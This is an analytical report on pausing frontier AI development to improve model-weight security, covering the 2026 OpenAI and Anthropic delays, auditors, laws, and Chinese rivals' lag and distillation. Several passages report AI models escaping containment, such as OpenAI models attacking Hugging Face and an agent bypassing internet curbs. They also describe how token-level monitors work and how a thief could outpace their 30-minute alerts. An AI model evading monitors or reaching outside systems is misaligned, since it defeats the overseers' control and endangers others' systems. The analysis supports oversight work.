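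Quick security improvements can delay slower ones, as the roadmap's history shows. One of Anthropic's projects was to try out working on isolated networks under extreme security. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of the roadmap, shows that in May 2026 it moved the deadline for the project's first stage from May to September so that staff could work on the list of broader improvements instead. By then the company also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might already exist.

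In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes and measured how much the restrictions slowed people down, but had set aside the corresponding physical security to do other work. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. Putting the quick fixes first was probably sensible for a company still racing, but a pause could give the same staff time for the slower work too.

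By 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less than Anthropic on protecting model weights. The table summarises these commitments, and its entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on AI Lab Watch.

| Developer and version | Protection promised for weights | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Strong protection against non-state attackers, with exceptions for insiders; protection against states later | Conditions for deploying or storing a model, but Anthropic could change them |
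| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least the ASL-3 measures; SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry | Delays only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A "High" standard that names no attackers, and a "Critical" one still to be written | Adjustable if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | SL2 to SL4, with about SL4 once AI research hardly needs people | Recommendations that may depend on other companies |

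AI Lab Watch thought that OpenAI's "High" standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better. None of these companies promised to reach SL5.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods.

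The scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't show how well any company protects its weights. They are also based on what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues criticise most companies for writing that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, often without making clear who had the final decision. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. A company with a framework like this could use a pause for almost anything and still claim to have followed the framework.

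### Resumption conditions

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, paused developers investigate the dangerous model and improve their defences, perhaps enough to withstand an attack by a state. They may resume only once they reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett think should perhaps be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The most important choice is who decides that a developer has met the condition. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme. Developers could each decide for themselves under public pressure, decide together under a contract, or leave the decision to an auditor they all use, or a law could give it to a regulator. Alaga and Schuett prefer the auditor or the regulator. A developer that judged itself would be tempted to restart early.

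A contract is more binding, but it raises the antitrust problem, and a developer could break it, pay the penalty and go on training. Using an auditor avoids some of these problems, although companies may not want to give one organisation so much power over their income. If different companies used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

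The rule for restarting affects how hard companies work on security. If each company may restart as soon as it passes its security inspection, one that finishes a month early gains a month's lead. This gives companies a competitive reason to improve security, but also makes cheating more tempting. If all must wait for the slowest, nobody gains from finishing early, and a company that is behind could hold up everyone else by working slowly. Letting companies restart separately seems better if inspectors can tell a real pass from a false one.

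Developers may also weaken the condition. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in the month it activated it, and dropped its promise of ASL-4 before it had to meet that standard. The company gave reasons for both changes, and some may have been good. But a company under pressure to restart can always find reasons for a change, so an outside body should have to approve any change to the condition during the pause.

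A company can also meet a condition without improving its security. It might define "insider" narrowly, apply the rules only to models above a very high threshold, or write good procedures that its staff ignore. A condition that specifies results is harder to satisfy this way. For example, it could require that testers who start with an ordinary researcher's laptop and password fail to copy any weights within a month, rather than require only that the company have access controls.

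### Outside tests

Starting testers inside the network also saves time. A state may spend a year recruiting an employee, but testers can assume the recruitment has succeeded, so the test can fit into a fairly short pause. It measures how much damage one compromised employee could do, but not how hard it would be to recruit that employee.

Anthropic's current outside reviews are much less demanding and don't require anyone to try to steal the model weights. Under its policy, a reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine its risk report if the report covers a model above the research automation threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers see a nearly complete copy and may publish their criticisms. Another outside review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked.

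Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included hiring outside teams to simulate insider attacks and attacks through software suppliers. But *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that only a government could determine whether a company had reached SL5, because hired testers can't legally plant spies, threaten people or tamper with other companies' software.

Security tests can mislead even when the testers are skilled. A company could show them one well-defended site while forgotten copies of the weights remain on servers elsewhere, so testers need a complete inventory of copies and permission to search for others. Testers who get most of their income from AI companies may hesitate to fail a customer, so a government could pay them instead and choose which company each one tests. A test result would also soon be out of date if the company changed its systems after passing.

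### Public money and legal duties

Public money can pay for security that protects other people more than the developer. In the earlier example, a subsidy of a little over 6 would lead the developer to buy the measures that cost 10 during a pause, and society would still benefit overall.

The government might easily overpay, because a company with $131 billion in the bank could claim to need help with work it was going to do anyway. Officials can reduce this risk by paying for specific expensive items, such as a shielded building, and holding back part of the money until the company passes a test.

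Government help can bring its own weaknesses. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how Chinese hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the American government, including forms in which applicants for security clearances list their debts and relationships. They also stole designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors. The speaker favoured a partnership because he thought governments had the best attackers, while many of the best defenders worked for technology companies. He also worried about giving a government exclusive control over powerful AI.

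Legal duties could change developers' behaviour even without a pause. In the two-developer example, a fine of more than 2 for failing to invest would make investing the better choice whatever the rival did. If regulators caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to be more than 20. The law could also make companies pay for harm from a stolen model. However, victims may never learn that the model was stolen, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns.

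Existing laws rely heavily on documents that developers write themselves. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The office can reject a poor framework, but it would need technical staff and access to laboratories to check whether a developer's practices matched a good one.

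California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. If each unit in the two-developer example stood for $1 billion, a fine would have to exceed $2 billion to change the decision.

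A law of this kind may even discourage strong promises, because a company that promises SL4 and reaches SL3 risks a fine, while one that promises only "appropriate" security risks very little. Companies can also separate their legal obligations from their ambitions. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document to meet the requirements of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

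Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that discussions of AI safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. A federal law could set a minimum level of protection for the most dangerous models and give government testers the right to check that companies meet it. But lawmakers might choose a detailed list of measures that would soon be outdated, or a level so low that every company already met it.

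Such a duty would matter most after the pause, when security measures would again slow development. A company that tightened access to its weights in order to restart could loosen it a month later to help its researchers catch up. Inspectors who came only on the day of the restart would miss this, so they would need the right to return without notice.

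## What the security delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training in 2026 and spent part of the time on security. The delays lasted only weeks and each company set its own terms, so they are poor evidence about a long pause enforced by a regulator. But they are the closest thing so far to a test of how developers use such time.

The two companies were mostly working on different problems. OpenAI wanted to keep its own models from reaching computers outside the laboratory. Anthropic mainly wanted to keep outsiders from stealing its weights and to improve the alignment of its next model. A measure that helps with one problem may be useless for another. Searching employees for hidden disks, for example, won't stop a model from breaking into another company over the internet.

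### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It did so after its models had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The tasks often involve running code or using other tools, so a badly contained model can do more damage at this stage than in the initial training run, when it only predicts text.

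During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and used smaller runs to study how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the hold ended on 28 August.

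OpenAI also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later opened a narrower, safer route for running code and reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. Many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety and alignment research. In effect, OpenAI applied a resumption condition to each job separately. Researchers who wanted their experiments back had reason to help with the upgrade, although OpenAI alone decided when an environment was good enough.

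The upgraded environments isolate untrusted code more strongly and allow fewer network connections. OpenAI also reduced the number of permanent access rights, removed shared services that might have been vulnerable, and began improving its security logs.

The new monitoring uses small programs that inspect a model's internal state at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause its work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first warning sign. These are targets, so they don't show how quickly staff actually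 respond.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run monitored models. Unlike a pause, this extra computing continues indefinitely. If running monitored models accounts for a quarter of the computing that limits OpenAI's research, monitoring would raise the total by 5 per cent and slow research by slightly less, or about two and a half weeks a year. By that rough estimate, monitoring would delay OpenAI's research more every year than the two-week pause did.

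Less than a month after the hold ended, OpenAI paused again. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company stopped one training run after a further incident on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether this pause has ended.

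The second pause suggests that August's work had not solved the containment problem. It might also mean that the new monitoring was working, if OpenAI caught an incident it would previously have missed. Both could be true, since a company that watches its models more closely will find more failures even while reducing them.

### Anthropic's delay and the work done during it

Anthropic also had containment failures. In October it disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Afterwards it suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. If Anthropic had been meeting OpenAI's new targets, its staff would have ended those sessions within about an hour of the first warning sign.

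The delay to protect model weights was a separate decision. Anthropic first disclosed it among the risk factors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. It had postponed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights and intellectual property. Five weeks after the filing, in his November essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and gave alignment as a second purpose.

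These are probably the same delay. Six weeks is more than a month, both statements concern the initial training of the next frontier model, and both give theft of the weights as a reason. The technology blog Tech Trenches treats them as one delay, and notes that Anthropic wrote in October that it had "recently" made the decision. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed that they are the same. It could conceivably have moved the start from September or October to November and then moved it again, which would make the total delay at least ten weeks.

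News reports have also confused the delay with other steps. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but Anthropic had postponed the start of training. The company separately held back the general release of some finished models until it had better software for detecting misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of another model while testing continued. These steps applied to finished models, so they did little to prevent theft of the weights.

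*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work indefinitely and is now moving more than 100 others. Most came from the teams that train models and make them run efficiently. This is the best available evidence against the objection that AI researchers have nothing useful to do during a pause.

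One hundred people working for six weeks provide about 12 person-years of labour. Anthropic has divided them among alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but hasn't said how many work on each. If a quarter work on security, they will provide about three person-years, and will spend some of that time learning an unfamiliar job. The transfer would be worth far more if it outlasted the delay, because the same 25 people would provide 25 person-years over a full year, whether or not the company was training a new model.

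Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The clusters resemble the weight enclaves in the SL5 Task Force's design. Anthropic's plan to train models there is important because training is harder to isolate than running a finished model. The company also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights.

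The clusters were already in place when Amodei published his essay on 30 November. The postponed training was due to start that month, so the delay was at most a month old, and Anthropic must have begun at least some of this work earlier. The delay may have helped Anthropic finish the work, or may only have kept the next model from arriving before the clusters were ready. Either would be useful, but a company that had started from nothing in November would have completed much less by January.

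Anthropic is also working to replace software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. This gives an attacker fewer suppliers to compromise. However, many outside programmers may have examined a popular program for years, while only Anthropic's staff and models will have examined its replacement.

### What 18,000 repairs show

Mathur reports that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Amodei considered this typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If he was right, the figure suggests that other developers have thousands of similar flaws, which attackers with good AI tools could also find. It also doesn't mean that Anthropic was unusually careless.

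The number is a weak measure of how much safer the weights have become. It might include trivial faults, such as an outdated program on a computer with no access to anything important. A single flaw in a system that gives access to the weights could matter more than thousands elsewhere. Anthropic may also have made many of the repairs before the delay.

A company can estimate how many serious flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose that one team finds 200 serious flaws, the other finds 150, and 100 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the flaws that the first team found. If it also found half of all the others, its 150 flaws are half of the total, so there are about 300. The teams have found 250 between them, so about 50 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones.

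### Measures that stop thieves and measures that contain models

Besides the delay, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It may use the model sooner for safety and security work. The table compares this and the other measures by the two problems the companies were trying to solve. The assessments are inferences from what each measure does, since neither company has published test results for the measures.

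| Measure | Against theft of weights | Against models reaching outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation and network limits | Helps by closing some routes through the research network | Helps directly |
| OpenAI's cut in permanent access rights | Helps, because a stolen account opens fewer systems | Helps if a model gets hold of an account |
| OpenAI's monitoring of models | Helps only if the thief works through a model | Helps if staff respond in time |
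| Anthropic's restricted clusters | Help directly | Probably help, depending on their connections |
| Anthropic's 18,000 repairs | Help where a flaw led towards the weights | Help where a model could have used the flaw |
| Anthropic's replacement of outside software | Helps against attacks through suppliers | Probably helps little |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Doesn't help | Gives staff some time to find bad behaviour |

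OpenAI's monitoring system tracks what models do, so a spy who copied the weight file directly might never trigger it. Even when the thief is a model, an alert that takes 30 minutes can come too late if the connection is fast. At 10 Gbit/s, copying a 2 TB model takes about 27 minutes, so the thief could have the whole file before the alarm. Limiting the connection to 1 MB/s would make the same alert very effective, because the thief could copy only 3.6 GB in an hour, or less than 0.2 per cent of the model.

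All the reported measures involve software, access rules or existing staff. A company can make such changes in weeks or months if it prioritizes them. New chips and shielded buildings take years, and neither company has reported finishing any during its delay. This fits the view that a short delay lets a developer fix weaknesses within its immediate control but does little to speed up the slowest parts of SL5.

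### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. Nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and outsiders may not see the new run begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to resume. Amodei wrote that the company now required a higher standard than it had met before, but he didn't specify the standard, so Anthropic can say it has met it whenever it likes.

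The prospectus partly answers the doubt about dates. Companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus also presents the delay as a risk to the business, and a company that invented a delay to look responsible would be unlikely to describe it that way. But the penalties give outsiders little assurance that security improved, because Anthropic could truthfully report a six-week delay that achieved little.

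Independent evaluators could provide better evidence. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could compare the old training schedule with the new one and ask to see what the reassigned staff had done. It isn't public whether any of them is checking the delay this way.

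METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. Its staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October and published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, which outsiders could not have made. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Evidence about security weaknesses would be at least as sensitive.

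Anthropic could make any extension of the delay easier to check. Before deciding in January, it could give the evaluators a written security standard and let them announce only whether the company had met it. The announcement would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, and a written standard would be harder for the company to lower out of impatience to resume.

The 14-day wait has a similar problem because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. A study of how models hide their reasoning, for example, might improve both safety and capability. Tech Trenches objects that nobody has promised to record which jobs used the new model or to publish the record. Evaluators with access to the records could review such studies, although they might disagree with the company about many of them.

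### What the delay cost Anthropic

Critics also argue that Anthropic gave up very little. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay didn't apply to any of them, so customers noticed nothing. Smaller research projects have also continued, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. If they recovered two of the six weeks, more capable weights would arrive only four weeks later than planned.

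The continued releases are consistent with a real delay, because postponing a training run can't affect sales until the resulting model would have gone on sale. They also matter for security, because a thief who broke in during December could still take the models Anthropic had finished in November.

Tech Trenches compares the six weeks with an earlier delay, when Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This commercial delay was longer, but it protected the weights less because Mythos already existed throughout. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the restricted version on the day Anthropic announced it, although this doesn't mean that the group obtained the weights.

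The delay could cost Anthropic revenue later, because more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Revenue was growing by 45 per cent a quarter, or about 19 per cent every six weeks. If all of that growth depended on new models and the delay pushed it back by the full six weeks, revenue would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion lower in a quarter as large as the third. The true loss is probably much smaller, since some growth comes from new customers for existing models and from ordinary improvements to those models.

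Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of Amodei's essay. This weakens the critics' argument that the rise shows the market saw no real sacrifice.

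Investors also had five weeks to learn about the delay before the shares rose on 30 November. Anthropic had disclosed it before pricing its shares at $83, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported it again on the first day of trading. Much of the cost investors expected from the delay should therefore already have been in the share price, so the rise can't measure that cost. The successful share sale is better evidence that investors considered the delay tolerable, although they were judging the whole company.

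The disclosure to investors and the announcement to the public fit a pattern that Tech Trenches criticizes. The blog says Anthropic presents the same decision as a business risk to one audience and as safety leadership to another, and tends to issue warnings about AI close to product launches or financing, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was doing the opposite in its prospectus by playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has reasons to make the sacrifice look small to shareholders and large to everyone else, so its own descriptions are a poor guide to how much it gave up.

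RogerDearnaley reads the announcement more favourably in the comments on StanislavKrym's post. He argues that it was more than a delay, because moving many researchers away from capability work was also a sacrifice. This seems right, and the staff transfer is harder than the delay to dismiss as a coincidence of the training schedule. A company between training runs might have idle chips, but its best engineers would normally be preparing the next run.

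Other critics think the delay was real but far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. His main concern is alignment, but his conclusion is even easier to defend for security against states, because six weeks closes only a small part of any plausible security gap.

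### The missing measurement

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the security level of its weights both before and after its delay, so the public knows that both companies did considerable work but not how much harder their weights became to steal. Anthropic could have gone from meeting most of SL3 to meeting part of SL4, or it could have strengthened many systems that a serious attacker would never have used.

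RAND's levels may also be too coarse to measure progress during a delay this short. A company might make its laboratory much harder to attack and still fail SL4 because it lacked one kind of equipment. The company would learn more from having the same outside team attack the laboratory before and after the work. Each time, the testers could be given an ordinary researcher's account and a week to reach the weights.

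Even then, a few tests would give an uncertain answer. Suppose four of ten attempts succeeded before the delay and one of ten succeeded afterwards. If security hadn't changed and five of the 20 attempts were bound to succeed, chance alone would put no more than one of those successes in the second group about 15 per cent of the time. The testers would learn more by recording how far each attempt got, how long it took and when the company noticed. If an attack that took two days before the delay took a week afterwards, and staff now spotted it within an hour, the company would have good evidence of progress even if the testers reached the weights both times.

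## Whether attackers and rivals gain ground during a pause

During a pause, foreign intelligence services keep working, and developers who haven't joined it keep training models. How secure a laboratory's weights are after the pause therefore depends both on how well the laboratory uses the time and on what these outsiders do in the meantime.

### Weights that already exist

A pause prevents the theft of models that nobody has trained yet, but it doesn't protect finished models, which stay on the laboratory's servers and go out of date more slowly than usual. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a frontier model stolen today would be about 21 points behind the frontier in 18 months, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, whereas it would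 still be at the frontier if all development stopped.

A long pause makes slow thefts worthwhile. At the 10 kB/s limit discussed earlier, a 2 TB model takes about 19 months to copy in compressed form. Normally the copy would be badly out of date when finished, but after a 19-month pause it would be nearly as good as any model in the world. A laboratory that expects a long pause therefore needs a lower transfer limit than one that replaces its best model every few months.

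Longer exposure can also outweigh better security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally stays at the frontier for six months and a thief has a 2 per cent chance of stealing it each month. The chance of theft during that period is about 11 per cent. If a pause extends the period to two years and better security halves the monthly risk, the chance rises to about 21 per cent.

But without the pause, the laboratory would have had four successive frontier models to protect over those two years, with about a 38 per cent chance of losing at least one. The later models would also have been more dangerous. In this example, the pause makes the current model more likely to be stolen while it matters, but makes the theft of some frontier model less likely. If security didn't improve, the chance of a theft would be about 38 per cent with or without the pause, and the pause's only benefit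 would be that the thief got an older model.

A paused laboratory also has less to defend. Training runs produce intermediate copies of the weights, and staff move new models between systems for testing, further training and release. If most of that work stops, the laboratory can delete surplus copies and keep the rest in one place.

Repairs can also catch up with new flaws during a pause. Suppose that changes to a laboratory's software introduce 20 serious flaws a month and that staff repair a quarter of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws levels off at 80, but if the changes stop, about 14 remain after six months and two or three after a year. The real benefit would be smaller, because building enclaves and moving researchers into them also changes the software.

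Governments could deter theft by threatening to punish it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority. A government could announce such a strategy at the start of a pause, years before any new building was ready. But the threat works only if the victim notices the theft and can show who was responsible, and skilled spies try to prevent both.

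### How far behind rivals are

A rival can also build an equal model itself instead of stealing the weights. The most important rivals are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Following closely includes theft, as well as training on the outputs of American models, using methods that American laboratories have already proven, and buying the same training data months later at a much lower price.

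IFP calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Figures from RAND's work on algorithmic insights lead to a similar estimate. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a nearly threefold gain, the combined gain is about 14-fold a year, so a 16-fold advantage is worth between 12 and 13 months.

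IFP estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures. ChinaTalk adds distillation's 6.5 months to the measured gap and gets 13 to 14 months.

The close match offers limited reassurance, because evidence on distillation is scarce and other estimates of its effect vary considerably. ChinaTalk suspects that the benefit of following is larger, since it includes more than distillation. It doubts that Chinese developers could make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and good ideas spread in both directions.

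The measured gap also depends on when companies release their models. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, although its headline figures seem to leave these months out. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos model by February 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu expected a Chinese equivalent before the end of the year, while IAPS expected one in February 2027. A thief who took the weights as soon as they existed could have gained most of a year.

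Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are also relevant. Epoch AI has made one, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. NDTV reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, and The Decoder reports one by CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate.

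| Estimate | Models compared with the closed or American frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
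| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Some of these organisations have reasons to favour the results they reported. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. But most of the figures are between four and eight months, even though the tests differ.

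All of these estimates measure how long ago the frontier had the ability that the follower has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower still needs to reach today's frontier, which is harder to estimate and matters more for a pause. Epoch AI's figures show that the two can differ. Open-weight models have been four months behind on average, but they have also been 8 points behind, which would take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

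The gap may soon grow because new American rules restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, this remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips supply another fifth. By the earlier calculation, losing both would put Chinese developers almost three months further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could reach nine months.

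Smaller companies could suffer more. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, who said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Huawei's chips might replace part of the lost computing by 2027.

### A pause longer than the lead

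Suppose that American developers stop completely and that a Chinese rival needs seven months to match their best model. If the rival steals the weights on the first day, it saves seven months of work. After four months, the same theft saves it only three. After seven months it saves nothing, because the rival already has an equal model.

The table shows how long into a pause the stolen weights would still be better than anything the rival had built. In the last row, the rival works at half its usual speed because it has no new American models to learn from.

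| Time the rival needs to catch up | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 14 months | 6 months | 12 months | 14 months |

Keeping the old weights secure from criminals and less advanced countries would still matter, but only while the rival kept its equally capable model private. Most leading Chinese AI companies publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Once one of them publishes an equally capable model, nobody needs to steal the American one for its abilities.

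This is a serious problem for an American pause meant to reach SL5 from a low starting point. In the earlier worked example, such a pause had to last between two and nearly five years. The new enclaves would protect the models American developers trained next, but a rival that needed seven months to catch up would match the old models long before the enclaves were ready.

It is uncertain how far the rival would then pull ahead. It could keep learning from existing American models until it caught up, but after that it would have to make advances on its own. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he thinks distillation can narrow the gap but will hardly ever let a company take the lead. A rival with a sixteenth of the computing power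 would probably advance more slowly on its own, but it would still advance while the Americans paused.

An American slowdown would use up the lead more gradually. If American progress fell from 14 points a year to 7 and the rival started 8 points behind, the rival would catch up in about 14 months at its old pace of 14 points a year. It would need 32 months if it slowed to 10 points a year because it had less to copy. ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to slow down too, so it thinks the United States could limit computing or the use of AI in research, or hold releases for longer, without losing its lead. Its conclusion does not cover a complete halt.

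Delaying model releases makes weight security more important. If American companies keep each model private for six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new outputs to train on. Theft is then one of the few ways left to benefit from those models, so states have more reason to attempt it.

### Routes that don't involve the weights

By ChinaTalk's figures, rivals already close about half of the lead that American computing power would otherwise provide by following American work. Stealing the best model's weights would close the other half at once. Preventing distillation could therefore protect roughly as many months of lead as preventing weight theft.

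Distillation works because a model's answers show skills that its developer may have produced through expensive trial and error. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

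Distillation isn't limited to a few leading laboratories. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that it had spread from research into ordinary industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the results depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training.

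Rivals can still distil a company's existing models if it keeps selling them during a pause. They should gain less as they exhaust what they can learn from those models, but the company can't undo the gains they have already made. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives China's AI industry lasting gains.

Developers can act against distillation without waiting for new chips or buildings. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data harvested fell by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies were assessing their own measures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

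Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the tools it uses. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can test that code, keep what works and train on it. Programming is a particularly harmful skill for rivals to copy, because it helps with both AI research and hacking.

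These measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, or about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter at its third-quarter rate. That is much less than the roughly $5 billion a quarter implied by the old guess about the cost of SL5. A developer with a short pause and a limited budget could reasonably start with these measures.

People can reveal algorithmic insights in conversation, so even a perfectly secure enclave for model weights wouldn't contain them. These insights are especially useful to a rival that is still training models while the laboratory that discovered them has paused. By the earlier arithmetic, a method that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about three months of progress, so two such methods could help a rival almost as much as the stolen weights of a model seven months ahead of its own.

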